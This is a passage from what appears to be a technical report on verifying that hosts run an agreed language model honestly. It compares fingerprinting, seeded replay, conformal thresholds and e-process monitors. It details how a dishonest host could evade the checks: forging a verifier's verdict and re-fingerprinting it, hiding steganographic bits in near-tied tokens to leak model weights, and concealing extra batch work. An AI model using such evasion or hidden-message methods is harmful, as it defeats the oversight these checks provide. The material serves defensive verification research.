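At temperature 0 there is no noise term, so the checker needs no seed and only has to confirm that each reported token had the highest or nearly the highest logit. Karvonen and colleagues stress in the ICML version of their paper that this check requires no cooperation from the company running the model, provided the weights are public.

A November 2025 test of this method covered five companies that offered Llama-3.1-8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's scores fell between those of a BF16 model and one with an FP8 cache, which fits its advertised settings. SiliconFlow's were close to those of an FP8 model, as advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template with different hidden instructions, which probably accounts for much of their divergence. A host that added an extra instruction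 to the AI verifier's prompt could cause similar divergence, and the score alone wouldn't distinguish this from an outdated template.

A company that knows audits use temperature 0 could run the correct model at that temperature and a cheaper one for everything else. This matters for a service with many kinds of customers, but for the AI verifier, the parties could require temperature 0 for every official run, which would also remove the problem of who chooses the seed. At other temperatures, a shared seed lets the checker later test any request the host logged.

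### Controlling false alarms

A high score shows that the host's computation differed from the reference, but it doesn't show that the host did anything malicious. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* (2026) studied models sabotaged to behave normally at full precision but maliciously once compressed to 4 bits. The researchers compared 4-bit models with a full-precision reference, using three small base models, two compression schemes and three types of sabotage. Token-DiFR flagged the honest 4-bit models along with the sabotaged ones. When the researchers compared each 4-bit model with an honest 4-bit baseline instead, they flagged every sabotaged model tested and no honest ones.

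If the agreement specifies BF16, Token-DiFR correctly flagged the honest 4-bit models too, because running one would breach the agreement. These flags are false alarms only if the parties have agreed to a compressed AI verifier and the checker replays it at full precision.

Even with the right baseline, the checker has to decide where to put the threshold. Conformal calibration is a standard way of doing this with a guaranteed limit on false alarms. Suppose the checker has scores for n honest replies and will accept a false-alarm rate of α. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one at position

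k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

as its threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) uses this rule to decide which of a model's answers to accept. With 999 honest replies and α = 0.01, the threshold is the 990th score. A new honest reply is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 possible ranks, so its chance of landing above the 990th score is at most 1 per cent. The scores can have any distribution, but the new reply must come from the same source as the old ones. The method also needs a lot of honest replies when α is small. At least 99 are necessary for a rate of 1 per cent, and 9,999 for one in 10,000.

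Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues apply this approach to replay with a shared seed in a companion paper, *A Conformal Layer for Fixed-Seed LLM Inference Verification*, due at an IEEE workshop in December 2026. Near ties are more common where the model's next-word prediction is uncertain. A single threshold for all tokens would therefore concentrate false alarms in uncertain passages, and a host whose reports were harder to judge would look more suspicious. The conformal layer addresses this by equalising the rate of false alarms per token across levels of uncertainty. It also adds a test for a whole reply, which limits the error for a single check but not for a checker who keeps testing indefinitely.

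A conformal threshold doesn't make the underlying score better at identifying cheats. *ConformalGuard* (2026), for example, uses one to decide when to block an AI system's actions. With false alarms limited to 1 per cent, a classifier based on GPT-4o had an actual false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, but the share of bad actions it caught fell from 89 to 56 per cent.

The guarantee also no longer holds if the set-up changes after calibration. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines this problem for changes in number format and temperature. For the two states, a software update on the host's machine or a new kind of facility whose records differ from those used in calibration could have the same effect. Either change would require new honest runs.

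### Speculative decoding

Many hosts use ordinary speculative decoding, the method that LLM-42 adapts, with a small draft model and a larger main model. Because the two models differ, the software needs extra random draws so that the final text follows the main model's probabilities.

Suppose the draft model gives "consistent", "unusual" and "normal" probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, while the main model gives them 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. If the draft model proposes "consistent", the software accepts it with probability 0.60/0.80, or 75 per cent. It always accepts the other two, because their probabilities are at least as high under the main model as under the draft model. After a rejection, it draws only from tokens with a higher probability under the main model, in proportion to the difference, and here the only such token is "unusual". Overall, "consistent" comes up 0.80 × 0.75 = 60 per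 cent of the time. "Unusual" comes up 15 per cent of the time as an accepted proposal and 20 per cent after a rejection, or 35 per cent in total. Both match the main model's probabilities.

The checker can't score these tokens with the ordinary formula. "Unusual" might be an accepted proposal or a replacement for a rejected one, and the two involve different draws. If the main model accepts every proposal, it adds one bonus token. Karvonen and colleagues propose that the host record which of the three cases applied to each token. The checker would then run both models over the text and calculate how likely the reported token was, given that case and the seed. If the formula is too complicated, the checker can instead add small random errors to the logits, repeat the draw about 1,000 times and count how often the reported token comes up.

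The record for each run would therefore have to include the draft model's weights, the number of tokens it proposes at a time, the exact acceptance rule and the case for each token. A checker should also confirm that the seed leads to the recorded case, because otherwise the host could choose whichever case made a token look most likely. Karvonen and colleagues haven't tested any of this, and each variant of speculative decoding would need its own version of the check. If the AI verifier runs at temperature 0, most of these difficulties go away, because under the standard method every token should be the main model's top choice, whatever the draft model proposed.

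## Comparing compact fingerprints of activations

Karvonen and colleagues found that even a compressed model usually produces the expected token, so most tokens give the checker almost no evidence. Its activations differ even when the tokens match, so comparing activations takes far fewer tokens. But the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B produces 8,192 bytes per token, or about five megabytes for a 600-token reply. Researchers have therefore designed fingerprints, which are summaries of a few bytes per token that are similar when the activations are similar.

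### Why a hash can't show closeness

A hash of the last hidden state changes completely whether a single bit differs or the host used another model, so the state checking with A100s can't use it to tell rounding differences from fraud.

Rounding the activations before hashing them doesn't help. If the host computes 2.49 and the checker computes 2.51, rounding to the nearest whole number gives 2 and 3. If only 1 per cent of 4,096 activations are that close to a rounding boundary, about 40 could round differently, and one is enough to change the hash.

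Locality-sensitive summaries are similar when their inputs are similar. The checker accepts two summaries if the distance between them is within a tolerance, rather than requiring them to be equal.

### How TOPLOC makes a fingerprint

The best-known fingerprint comes from *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML. Its developers work at Prime Intellect, a company that trains and runs models on computers belonging to strangers. The host's software makes a fingerprint as follows:

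1. It collects the last hidden state for 32 generated tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers.
2. It picks out the 128 largest numbers and notes the position and value of each.
3. It shortens the positions, because two bytes can't hold a number above 65,535. It divides each position by a number m and keeps the remainder, choosing m so that all 128 remainders are different. This m is called an injective modulus.
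4. It finds the polynomial that passes through 128 points, where x is a position's remainder and y is the activation's 16 bits read as an integer.
5. It stores m and the polynomial's 128 coefficients. At two bytes each, they take up 258 bytes.

The checker replays the text, finds its own 128 largest numbers and evaluates the host's polynomial at their positions. Wherever both picked the same position, the polynomial returns the host's value. The host therefore doesn't need to store a list of positions, which would take at least as much space as the values.

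All the arithmetic is modulo a prime number, so each coefficient is a whole number and nothing has to be rounded. The example in Prime Intellect's *TOPLOC* software library uses the prime 65,497, which is larger than any finite BF16 number read as an integer.

The fingerprint keeps the largest activations because rounding affects them least in relative terms. Each activation is the sum of many terms, and adding them in a different order shifts the total by an amount that depends on their size. A small total can result from large positive and negative terms cancelling, so it may shift by about as much as a large total. A shift of 0.02 changes an activation of 20 by 0.1 per cent, but it can double an activation of 0.02 or reduce it to zero. The largest activations also tend to stay the largest, except for a few near the cutoff.

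### A small encoding by hand

Suppose there are only 21 activations, at positions 0 to 20. The fingerprint keeps the largest three, and the arithmetic is modulo 11. The host's largest activations are 5 at position 3, 8 at position 14 and 4 at position 20.

Dividing the positions by 11 leaves remainders of 3, 3 and 9, which won't do because two are the same. Dividing by 10 leaves 3, 4 and 0, so m is 10. The polynomial has to pass through the points (3, 5), (4, 8) and (0, 4), and the one that does is

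P(x) = 4 + 2x + 8x² (mod 11)

For example, P(3) = 4 + 6 + 72 = 82, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 11. The complete fingerprint is the four numbers 10, 4, 2 and 8.

The checker's chip rounds differently. It gets 7 at position 14, and position 12, with a value of 4, narrowly replaces position 20 in third place.

| Checker's position | Remainder after dividing by 10 | Value from the host's polynomial | Checker's own value |
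|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 14 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| 12 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

Position 3 matches exactly and position 14 is off by one. Position 12 wasn't among the host's three, so the polynomial returns an arbitrary number there. With 65,497 possible outputs, an arbitrary number would rarely be close to the right one.

### TOPLOC's thresholds

For each of the 128 positions, the checker first compares the exponents of the two values. If they match, it counts how many steps apart the fraction bits, or mantissas, are. With BF16 activations, a fingerprint passes if it meets three conditions:

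- no more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ
- the mean mantissa difference is no more than 10 steps
- the median mantissa difference is no more than 8 steps

The limit on exponents has to be generous because two almost equal numbers can have different exponents. For example, 1.9921875 and 2 are adjacent values in BF16, but their exponents differ. The limit also allows for positions that appear in only one party's top 128.

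In Ong and colleagues' tests, every honest run stayed within these limits, even when the host and the checker used different GPUs or attention kernels. Runs with a different model or an altered prompt fell clearly outside them, and the paper reports 100 per cent accuracy.

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in 2025 when it trained a 32-billion-parameter model partly on volunteers' GPUs. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that making the fingerprints slowed text generation by about 1 per cent, because a CPU built them while the GPU kept generating. Trusted machines then checked the fingerprints by prefill.

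The fingerprints would add little to the host's record. A 600-token reply needs 19, and in the library's example, a prompt of any length adds one more. These 20 fingerprints take up about five kilobytes, compared with about 25 kilobytes for the rest of the record.

### Activation-DiFR

TOPLOC ignores all but the largest activations. In the same paper as Token-DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues propose an alternative, Activation-DiFR, which draws on all of them. Let a be the host's last hidden state for one token, a list of D numbers, and let â be the checker's. From a shared seed, both parties generate the same random matrix P, which has k rows and D columns, with k much smaller than D. The rows have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The host records

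f = Pa

which is only k numbers. The checker computes f̂ = Pâ and measures the distance

d = ‖f − f̂‖

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

Multiplying by P projects the activations onto k random directions. Because f − f̂ equals P(a − â), the distance between the fingerprints depends only on the difference between the two hidden states. This distance changes whether a fault alters many small activations or a few large ones.

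The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a mathematical result from 1984, explains why so few numbers can be enough. Take any n points in D dimensions and an error ε between 0 and 1. If k is at least a constant times ln n / ε², a random projection very probably satisfies

(1 − ε)‖a − b‖² ≤ (D/k)‖Pa − Pb‖² ≤ (1 + ε)‖a − b‖²

for every pair of points a and b. The factor D/k corrects for the shrinking that every projection causes. The required k depends on the number of points and the accuracy, but not on D, so a model with longer hidden states doesn't need a longer fingerprint.

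Suppose D is 4,096 and k is 8. A projection then shrinks distances by a factor of about 23. If rounding on the state's A100s puts the two hidden states 2 apart, the fingerprints will typically be about 0.09 apart. If the host ran a compressed model and the hidden states are 10 apart, the fingerprints will be about 0.44 apart.

With k directions, a single measurement of the squared distance typically differs from its expected value by a fraction of about √(2/k), which is 50 per cent for k = 8 and 25 per cent for k = 32. The checker can reduce this error by averaging over several tokens.

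The projection adds almost no computation for the host. With k = 32, it takes about 131,000 multiplications per token, while running a model with eight billion weights takes about eight billion.

### Detection from a few tokens

Karvonen and colleagues tested Activation-DiFR on the same runs as Token-DiFR. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B. It uses the last section's strict AUC, which counts only thresholds that flag fewer than 1 per cent of honest batches.

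| Tokens per batch | 4-bit weights | FP8 KV cache | Wrong seed | Temperature 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.666 | 0.512 | 0.508 | 0.508 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.571 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.700 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 0.929 | 0.507 | 0.508 |
| 16 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.506 | 0.507 |

In the paper's headline result, Activation-DiFR detects 4-bit weights from two tokens with an ordinary AUC above 0.999. Two tokens score 0.985 on the strict measure, so a cautious checker would want four. Token-DiFR needed between 300 and 1,000 tokens to detect the same fault, and thousands to detect the compressed cache, which Activation-DiFR detects with about 16.

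A 600-token reply contains many times the number of fingerprints needed to detect a compressed cache, so a checker can judge one reply at a time instead of a whole batch.

The results in the last two columns are no better than guessing, however many tokens the checker uses. The seed and temperature affect only how the software draws a token from the logits, and the last hidden state is computed before that step.

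Karvonen and colleagues also compared how large a fingerprint Activation-DiFR and TOPLOC each need to detect an FP8 cache. For each method, they varied how many numbers the host kept per token and how many tokens it fingerprinted, then found the smallest fingerprint that reached a given strict AUC. The table shows the results in bytes per token for Qwen3-30B-A3B, with the checker on an H200.

| Strict AUC | Host on H200, Activation-DiFR | Host on H200, TOPLOC | Host on A100, Activation-DiFR | Host on A100, TOPLOC |
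|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 1.4 | 7.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.44 | 2 | 14.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 7.25 | 32 |
| 0.9999 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 30 | 54 |

Activation-DiFR needs less data than TOPLOC in every case. Both methods need more data when the chips differ, because the differences between honest runs are larger and make the fault harder to detect. At an AUC of 0.999, the amount Activation-DiFR needs rises from 0.28 to 7.25 bytes, compared with 32 bytes for TOPLOC.

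These figures count one byte for every number kept, whereas TOPLOC's published format uses two, so they are better for comparing the methods than for planning storage. The savings matter less to the two states than to a company that sends a fingerprint with every reply. For 600 tokens, a fingerprint takes about 4 kilobytes at 7.25 bytes per token and 19 kilobytes at 32 bytes per token, and a host can easily store either. The stronger reasons to prefer Activation-DiFR are that it is simpler and uses the whole hidden state.

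### How far to trust TOPLOC's 100 per cent

TOPLOC's perfect score applies only to the faults that its developers tested, and among those, runs in FP8 fell only just outside the limits. Karvonen and colleagues write that TOPLOC's single set of thresholds, meant to work for every model, fails to detect small changes such as compressed weights.

One BF16 step is between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of a number's value, so allowing a mean difference of 10 steps lets the largest activations be off by about 4 to 8 per cent. In the library's example, multiplying every activation by 1.01 gives mean differences of only 1 to 2 steps. A compressed model that changed the largest activations by 3 per cent would probably pass the check.

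Judging each fingerprint separately also ignores evidence. Suppose honest runs of the AI verifier average 2 steps and a compressed version averages 7. Every fingerprint from the compressed version could pass the limit of 10, but the average over a whole reply would reveal the difference.

When Karvonen and colleagues calibrated thresholds on honest runs of each model, TOPLOC's fingerprints also contained enough information to detect 4-bit weights from a few tokens, and an FP8 cache given enough data. The two states should therefore set their own thresholds for the AI verifier rather than use the published ones, based on honest H100 runs replayed on A100s.

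*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a later fingerprint, grail Proof, that adapts its tolerance to differences between hardware. It is used to check text that strangers' computers generate for training. It selects the 32 largest activations per token and reduces them to a four-byte sketch.

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) report less favourable results for TOPLOC in *TensorCommitments*, which presents a competing method that commits to activations cryptographically and lets a checker without a GPU test some of them. TOPLOC detected 82.6 per cent of attacks overall, compared with 96 per cent for their method. It was nearly perfect on the kinds of attack its developers had used, but weaker when the attacker added noise inside the model or swapped a few words in the prompt. The exact percentages deserve little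 weight, because the paper gives the uncompressed last-layer activations a detection rate of 0 per cent while describing them as a high-accuracy upper bound. Still, it is plausible that a small change to the prompt would leave the largest activations nearly the same.

*VeriLLM* (2025) objects that TOPLOC relies on a trusted third party to repeat the computation. This is a serious problem in an open network where nobody trusts anyone else, but less so here, because each state can repeat the computation itself if it has the AI verifier's weights.

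### Comparing log-probabilities

Both fingerprints require access to the model's hidden states, which ordinary inference software doesn't return. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) describes a method that the company Inference.net developed for its network of independent GPU owners. The method instead uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens. Programs such as vLLM and SGLang already return these on request.

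For each generated token, the host records the 20 most likely tokens and their log-probabilities, rounded to the nearest thousandth. The compressed record takes 25 to 31 bytes per token. The checker picks ten positions at random, recomputes the log-probabilities there, and keeps the tokens that appear in both lists. It then applies the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and converts it into a p-value. The host passes if the p-value is at least 0.95.

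Singh reports p-values above 0.999 for honest runs of Llama-3.2-3B on an H100 and on an RTX 4090, a consumer chip. The p-value was about 0.15 for an FP8 version of the model and about 0.006 for a smaller model.

The p-value here is a similarity score rather than a p-value in the usual sense. Honest hosts score above 0.95 because the two sets of numbers are almost copies of each other. If the sets were independent samples from the same distribution, an honest host would score that high only about 5 per cent of the time. A checker would have to calibrate the score on honest runs to know the rate of false alarms.

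### Text that the model didn't write

As with the hash of a late hidden state, a host can get a perfect fingerprint for text it made up. If the AI verifier ends its reply with "violation", the host can change the word to "compliant" and compute the fingerprints with a prefill pass over the edited text.

A matching fingerprint shows that the model could have processed this text and produced these activations, but not that the model generated the text. Karvonen and colleagues describe this as the difference between reconstructability and generation authenticity.

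They argue that fingerprints still remove the main commercial motive for cheating, because a company that uses a compressed model to save money would also have to run the correct model to get valid fingerprints. But the company could still save some money by writing the reply with a small model and using the correct one only for prefill, which is much faster than decode. A host that wants to change the AI verifier's verdict isn't trying to save money, and one extra prefill pass takes little compute.

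Singh says that LOGIC solves this problem and that TOPLOC doesn't, on the mistaken grounds that TOPLOC checks only the processing of the prompt. TOPLOC makes a fingerprint for every 32 generated tokens. LOGIC catches a host that generates text with a small model and reports that model's log-probabilities. But the host could avoid detection by running the correct model over the finished text and reporting the log-probabilities from that run. Karvonen and colleagues count LOGIC among the methods with this weakness.

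For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect added checks on the tokens themselves. One check computes the probability that the correct model gives to each reported token. If the correct model generated the text, most of these probabilities are close to 1. If a smaller model generated it, a second cluster appears near 0, because the smaller model sometimes picks words to which the larger one gives a very low probability. Another check guards against replies cut short to save computation. To pass, a reply that stops before the maximum length must end at a point where the model gave the end-of-text marker a probability above 10 per cent.

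These checks can expose a host that wrote whole replies with the wrong model. They would be much less likely to expose a single edited verdict, which adds only one improbable token to a reply that may already contain several without any tampering.

### Pairing a fingerprint with the seed

Prime Intellect acknowledged in *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) that the original TOPLOC couldn't detect changes in sampling or arbitrary text fed through the model. To close this gap, it announced a second version that also checks each token against Gumbel noise reproduced from a shared seed, the same idea as Token-DiFR. Karvonen and colleagues likewise recommend using Activation-DiFR and Token-DiFR together when the stakes are high.

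The fingerprint tests the last hidden state, and the seed tests the token chosen from it. In the example, the fingerprint just before the verdict would match, but sampling with the seed would produce "violation" instead of the reported "compliant". At temperature 0, the verifier can check the word from the hidden state without a seed.

A fingerprint can also help to judge a close call. Suppose "compliant" falls short of the state's own pick by 0.4, and the host blames an unusually large rounding error on its H100. Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state. If w₁ and w₂ are the lists of weights for the two words, then rounding in the hidden state can change the gap between their logits by at most

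‖w₁ − w₂‖ × ‖a − â‖

The state knows w₁ and w₂ from the model's weights and can estimate ‖a − â‖ from the fingerprint at that position. If the estimated bound is well below 0.4, the host's explanation is implausible. If the distance is unusually large, the explanation could be true. For instance, a mixture-of-experts layer may have picked a different expert. The estimate is rough when k is small, so the host should keep a longer fingerprint for the verdict token than for the rest of the reply.

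## What a dishonest host can hide within the tolerance

A checker who allows for rounding differences has to accept more than one token at some positions, so the host can choose which one to report. An honest host reports the token its chip computed. A covert adversary, which cheats only when it is unlikely to be caught, could use this choice to hide messages in the text or extra work in the batch. Checkers can calculate the most that any such scheme could hide, even though they can't anticipate every scheme.

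### How much an accepted token can carry

In the earlier example, "consistent" and "unusual" were almost tied after "The power readings are", so a checker on a different chip would accept either. The host's choice between them could therefore carry one bit of information to someone who knew what to look for. A choice among four accepted tokens could carry two bits. If the checker accepts only one token, the host has no choice and can't hide anything there. Rinberg and colleagues turn this into a limit for a whole reply. If Aₜ is the set of tokens that the checker would accept at position t, the reply can hide at most

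log₂|A₁| + log₂|A₂| + log₂|A₃| + …

bits, however cleverly the host encodes its message.

Steganography means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content. It matters for an agreement because a host that secretly trained a model in a monitored data centre would still have to get the model out. Inspectors can restrict most connections, but a data centre that serves customers has to send text to those customers. Rinberg and colleagues considered a similar case, in which a thief who controls a company's server wants to steal the model's weights.

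They model the problem as a game:

1. A random process produces a secret of n bits and a seed for sampling.
2. The sender, who controls the server, sees both and writes a reply.
3. A warden, who knows the seed, inspects the reply. If the warden flags it, the sender loses.
4. An accomplice outside reads the reply. The sender and the accomplice win if the accomplice recovers all n bits.

The secret is random because model weights, like random bits, can't be compressed much. The sender and the accomplice may agree on any code in advance, and both know the model's probabilities. In the basic version the accomplice also knows the seed.

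Suppose the warden would pass S different replies. The accomplice can then distinguish at most S of the 2ⁿ possible secrets, so the chance of winning is at most S/2ⁿ. The replies can carry C = log₂ S bits, so this bound equals 2^(C − n), and it halves with each bit by which the secret exceeds that capacity.

The limit is lower if the accomplice doesn't have the seed. In the experiments, rounding left more than one possible token at only about 2 per cent of positions. If each of these positions allows two tokens, and the host has little time to search for replies with more such positions, the capacity is only slightly above 0.02 bits per token. This figure depends on the prompts, since some may produce many more near ties than others. Another theorem in the paper covers a server that has to request its random numbers one token at a time. Rinberg and colleagues present it as the stronger result,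 but with the same 2 per cent its formula gives a much looser limit of 0.86 bits per token.

### The result for Qwen3-30B-A3B

To measure the capacity, Rinberg and colleagues had four models each answer 500 chat prompts in replies of up to 500 tokens. They scored the tokens with a version of Token-DiFR, which measures how far a token falls short of the checker's pick, and counted how many tokens would pass at each position.

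The score alone didn't work well, because about 0.1 per cent of Qwen3-30B-A3B's honest tokens got the worst possible score, tied with many nonsense tokens. A threshold loose enough to accept those honest tokens would accept the nonsense too. The researchers added a second test, the token's rank by raw logit. They call a token with a poor score "suspicious" if it ranks near the top and "dangerous" if it doesn't. With the rank cutoff set at eight, a suspicious token counts as carrying three bits and a dangerous one about 17, the most any token in the vocabulary could carry.

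This scheme cut the data a thief could hide in Qwen3-30B-A3B's output to less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. That would slow theft by a factor of at least 200, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The protection was slightly weaker with prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens.

The paper gives inconsistent rates of false alarms. Its abstract gives a rate below 10⁻² (1 per cent), but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² per cent, a hundred times lower. The results section refers to a graph instead of stating a single figure. Similar graphs in the appendix show the rate in per cent, so the abstract probably omits a per cent sign. The difference matters because the rate applies to each token. About 6 per cent of honest 600-token replies would contain a token wrongly called dangerous if the rate were 0.01 per cent, and nearly all would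 if it were 1 per cent.

### What 0.1 bits per token means for a data centre

Cankaya and colleagues use the lower false-alarm rate and convert the result into bits. Qwen3-30B-A3B has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so an unrestricted choice of token carries about 17 bits, and 0.5 per cent of that is roughly 0.1 bits per token.

They apply this to a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens per second:

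200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40,000,000 bits per second

At 40 megabits per second, sending a terabyte (eight trillion bits) would take 200,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days. Without any check, the same data centre could send it in about 20 minutes. The check slows the transfer by a factor of about 200, as before, but this data centre produces far more text than the server in the 200-day example.

This estimate is a worst case in that it assumes every GPU is always busy, the host controls every reply, and the host uses all the freedom the checker allows. But it comes from ordinary chat prompts, and a host that could choose its prompts might have more freedom.

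If the host used only the AI verifier's output, and the verifier wrote 300 reports a day of 600 tokens each, the host could hide about two kilobytes a day. Leaking a terabyte at that rate would take more than a million years, but two kilobytes is enough for a password, an encryption key or a short summary of a facility's secrets.

Better control over the software can reduce how much a host can hide. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt 1,000 times with the same seed and looked for positions where identical preceding text led to different next tokens. About 5 per cent of positions branched with OpenAI's 4o-mini, compared with 0.2 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B on their own vLLM server. They also suggest that the server choose among plausible tokens by a fixed rule, such as alphabetical order. Cankaya and colleagues propose that a separate device add a little noise to the highest logits and pick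 the token, so that the host no longer chooses between tokens with nearly equal scores. Communicating with the device would add microseconds to a decode step of about 30 milliseconds.

### Monitoring for months without false accusations

A host that deviates only slightly may never produce a reply that looks suspicious by itself, so the checker has to combine evidence from many replies. But repeated testing increases the risk of a false accusation. If each honest reply has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing a test, an honest host has a 63 per cent chance of failing at least once in 100 replies.

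Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested a simple rule that used the three-way classification and raised an alarm at the first dangerous token. It performed badly. In sequences of 250 replies, it falsely flagged an honest server at least 98 per cent of the time, but it never raised an alarm when a host hid messages without knowing the seed.

Their alternative is an e-process, a running total of evidence that starts at 1 and changes after every reply. The update is

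Mⱼ = Mⱼ₋₁ × (1 + λ(Aⱼ − q))

where Aⱼ is 1 if reply j contains a certain kind of mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The number q is a cautious upper estimate of how often honest replies contain one. The number λ sets how strongly the total reacts, and the checker chooses it from earlier replies only.

Suppose at most 5 per cent of honest replies contain such a mismatch, but about 20 per cent of the host's recent replies have. The method sets λ to about 3.2. A reply with a mismatch then multiplies the total by 4, and a reply without one multiplies it by 0.84. For an honest host, the average factor is at most

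0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.84 = 1

so the total has no tendency to grow. If the true rate is 20 per cent, the total typically passes 200 after about 40 replies.

The checker raises an alarm when its running total reaches 200. By Ville's inequality, a positive total that starts at 1 and isn't expected to grow has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of ever reaching 200. Allowing another 0.5 per cent for an unlucky calibration limits the overall chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent. This limit holds even if the checker looks at the total after every reply and stops at any point.

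Honest mismatches are common but mostly occur at near ties, so the method also uses the gap between the scores of the checker's top two tokens. It computes seven totals, each with a different minimum gap, and averages them.

In the experiments, the e-process never raised an alarm on honest replies. It detected every host that hid messages without knowing the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies, depending on the model. A host that knows the seed can confine its deviations to near ties, which makes them much harder to distinguish from rounding. The table shows the percentage of these 250-reply sequences that triggered an alarm, with the hidden bits per token in brackets.

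| Model | Lowest rate tested | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0 (0.007) | 46 (0.018) | 100 (0.036) |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 (0.010) | 100 (0.026) | 100 (0.047) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0 (0.010) | 0 (0.024) | 2 (0.046) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0 (0.007) | 0 (0.017) | 0 (0.030) |

The monitor missed every sequence from Qwen3-30B-A3B, the model behind the 0.5 per cent result. That model's honest mismatches often occur at wide gaps, so the host's mismatches at near ties didn't stand out. At 0.03 bits per token, the large data centre could send a terabyte in about a week, and the AI verifier could reveal a 256-bit encryption key in about 15 replies.

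A longer calibration would probably help, because the researchers estimated the rates from only 125 honest replies. With that sample, the upper estimate is about 5.6 per cent even for a mismatch that never occurred during calibration. With 12,500 replies, it would fall to about 0.06 per cent, and the monitor could react to much smaller excesses. As with a conformal threshold, the guarantee holds only if the set-up stays the same and the host was honest during calibration.

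### Extra requests in a batch

Decode leaves much of a chip's computing capacity unused, so a host can add undeclared requests to a batch with little slowdown. Suppose the company declares a batch of 41 requests but processes 60. With ordinary kernels, the larger batch often changes the order of additions, so some bits differ when the state with H100s replays the AI verifier's request in a batch of 41.

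Changing the batch size leaves no trace when it doesn't affect the result. This happened in Cankaya's tests with long prefills and with some neighbouring batch sizes in decode. Cankaya's earlier post *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI* (2025) reports that replaying on a different type of chip also hides the trace, because rounding differences between the chips are larger than those caused by batch size. The state with A100s would therefore need an emulator to check the batch size, though it could still detect a different attention algorithm or number format without one.

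Batch-invariant kernels give a request the same output bits in any batch. This makes re-execution easier, but it also removes the trace that batch size leaves in the output, so the company's reply would be identical whether it processed 41 requests or 60.

Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require a kernel whose results depend on a property that the agreement regulates. The results of ordinary kernels already depend on batch size, but not reliably. A purpose-built kernel could in principle make this dependence reliable by using a different order of additions for every batch size, but Cankaya doesn't design one. The checker would also have to rebuild each batch.

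The alternative is to use batch-invariant kernels and have the host log its batch sizes. But a false entry wouldn't change any result, so the checker would have to trust the log. Kernels whose results depend on the batch size let the checker test it, so they are the better choice for a data centre where the agreement limits total computing. A small machine that runs only the AI verifier has less capacity to misuse, so easier re-execution probably matters more there.

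Neither approach shows what the chip did between one declared pass and the next. For that, the parties need evidence from outside the computation.

### Evidence from power meters

A power meter is one possible source of evidence of hidden work, because every operation uses energy. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculate how much hidden work a meter could miss. On an A100, they measured between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per declared 16-bit operation, depending mainly on the numbers involved. A hidden 8-bit operation could use as little as 0.51 picojoules. If the declared operations use close to 1.10 picojoules each but the checker has to allow for 2.19, the difference could power about two hidden operations per declared one.

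The hidden work also needs time on the chip, and declared work that takes up a fraction h of the chip's capacity leaves only 1 − h. In the worst case, h is 0.42 and a meter alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's full declared capacity, because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as 16-bit ones and so double the remaining 0.58. This is an upper limit, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that hid at least 0.41 times the declared capacity.

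Re-execution makes the meter more useful because the checker can run the declared work under the same conditions and learn how much energy that work should have used. With this and the other restrictions that Kimpson and colleagues consider, the limit falls to 0.059. A fully occupied chip has no room for hidden work, but decode rarely uses close to a chip's full computing capacity.

Meters may be better at detecting a hidden training run, which repeats the same cycle of work and so makes the power draw rise and fall in a regular pattern. The same three researchers simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). When the operator didn't try to hide the training, their method detected at least 96 per cent of training runs against a declared inference workload, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. Against the most effective disguise they tested, it still detected at least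 87 per cent over a day. The method only detects training, so it wouldn't reveal 19 extra requests in a batch.

### What bit-exact checking closes

If the checker can reproduce every bit, it accepts only one token at each position, so the host can no longer hide a message by choosing between nearly tied tokens. The table shows how this gap and the others depend on the type of check.

| What the host might do | Check within a tolerance | Bit-exact check, ordinary kernels | Bit-exact check, batch-invariant kernels |
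|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between near-tied tokens | Up to about 0.1 bits per token | Closed | Closed |
| Alter the software slightly | May pass | Detected if any compared bit changes | Detected if any compared bit changes |
| Add requests to a declared batch | Usually hidden | Often detected in decode | Hidden |
| Run work between declared passes | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Choose the sampling seed | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
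| Send signals through timing or failures | Open | Open | Open |
| Give the model a false input | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

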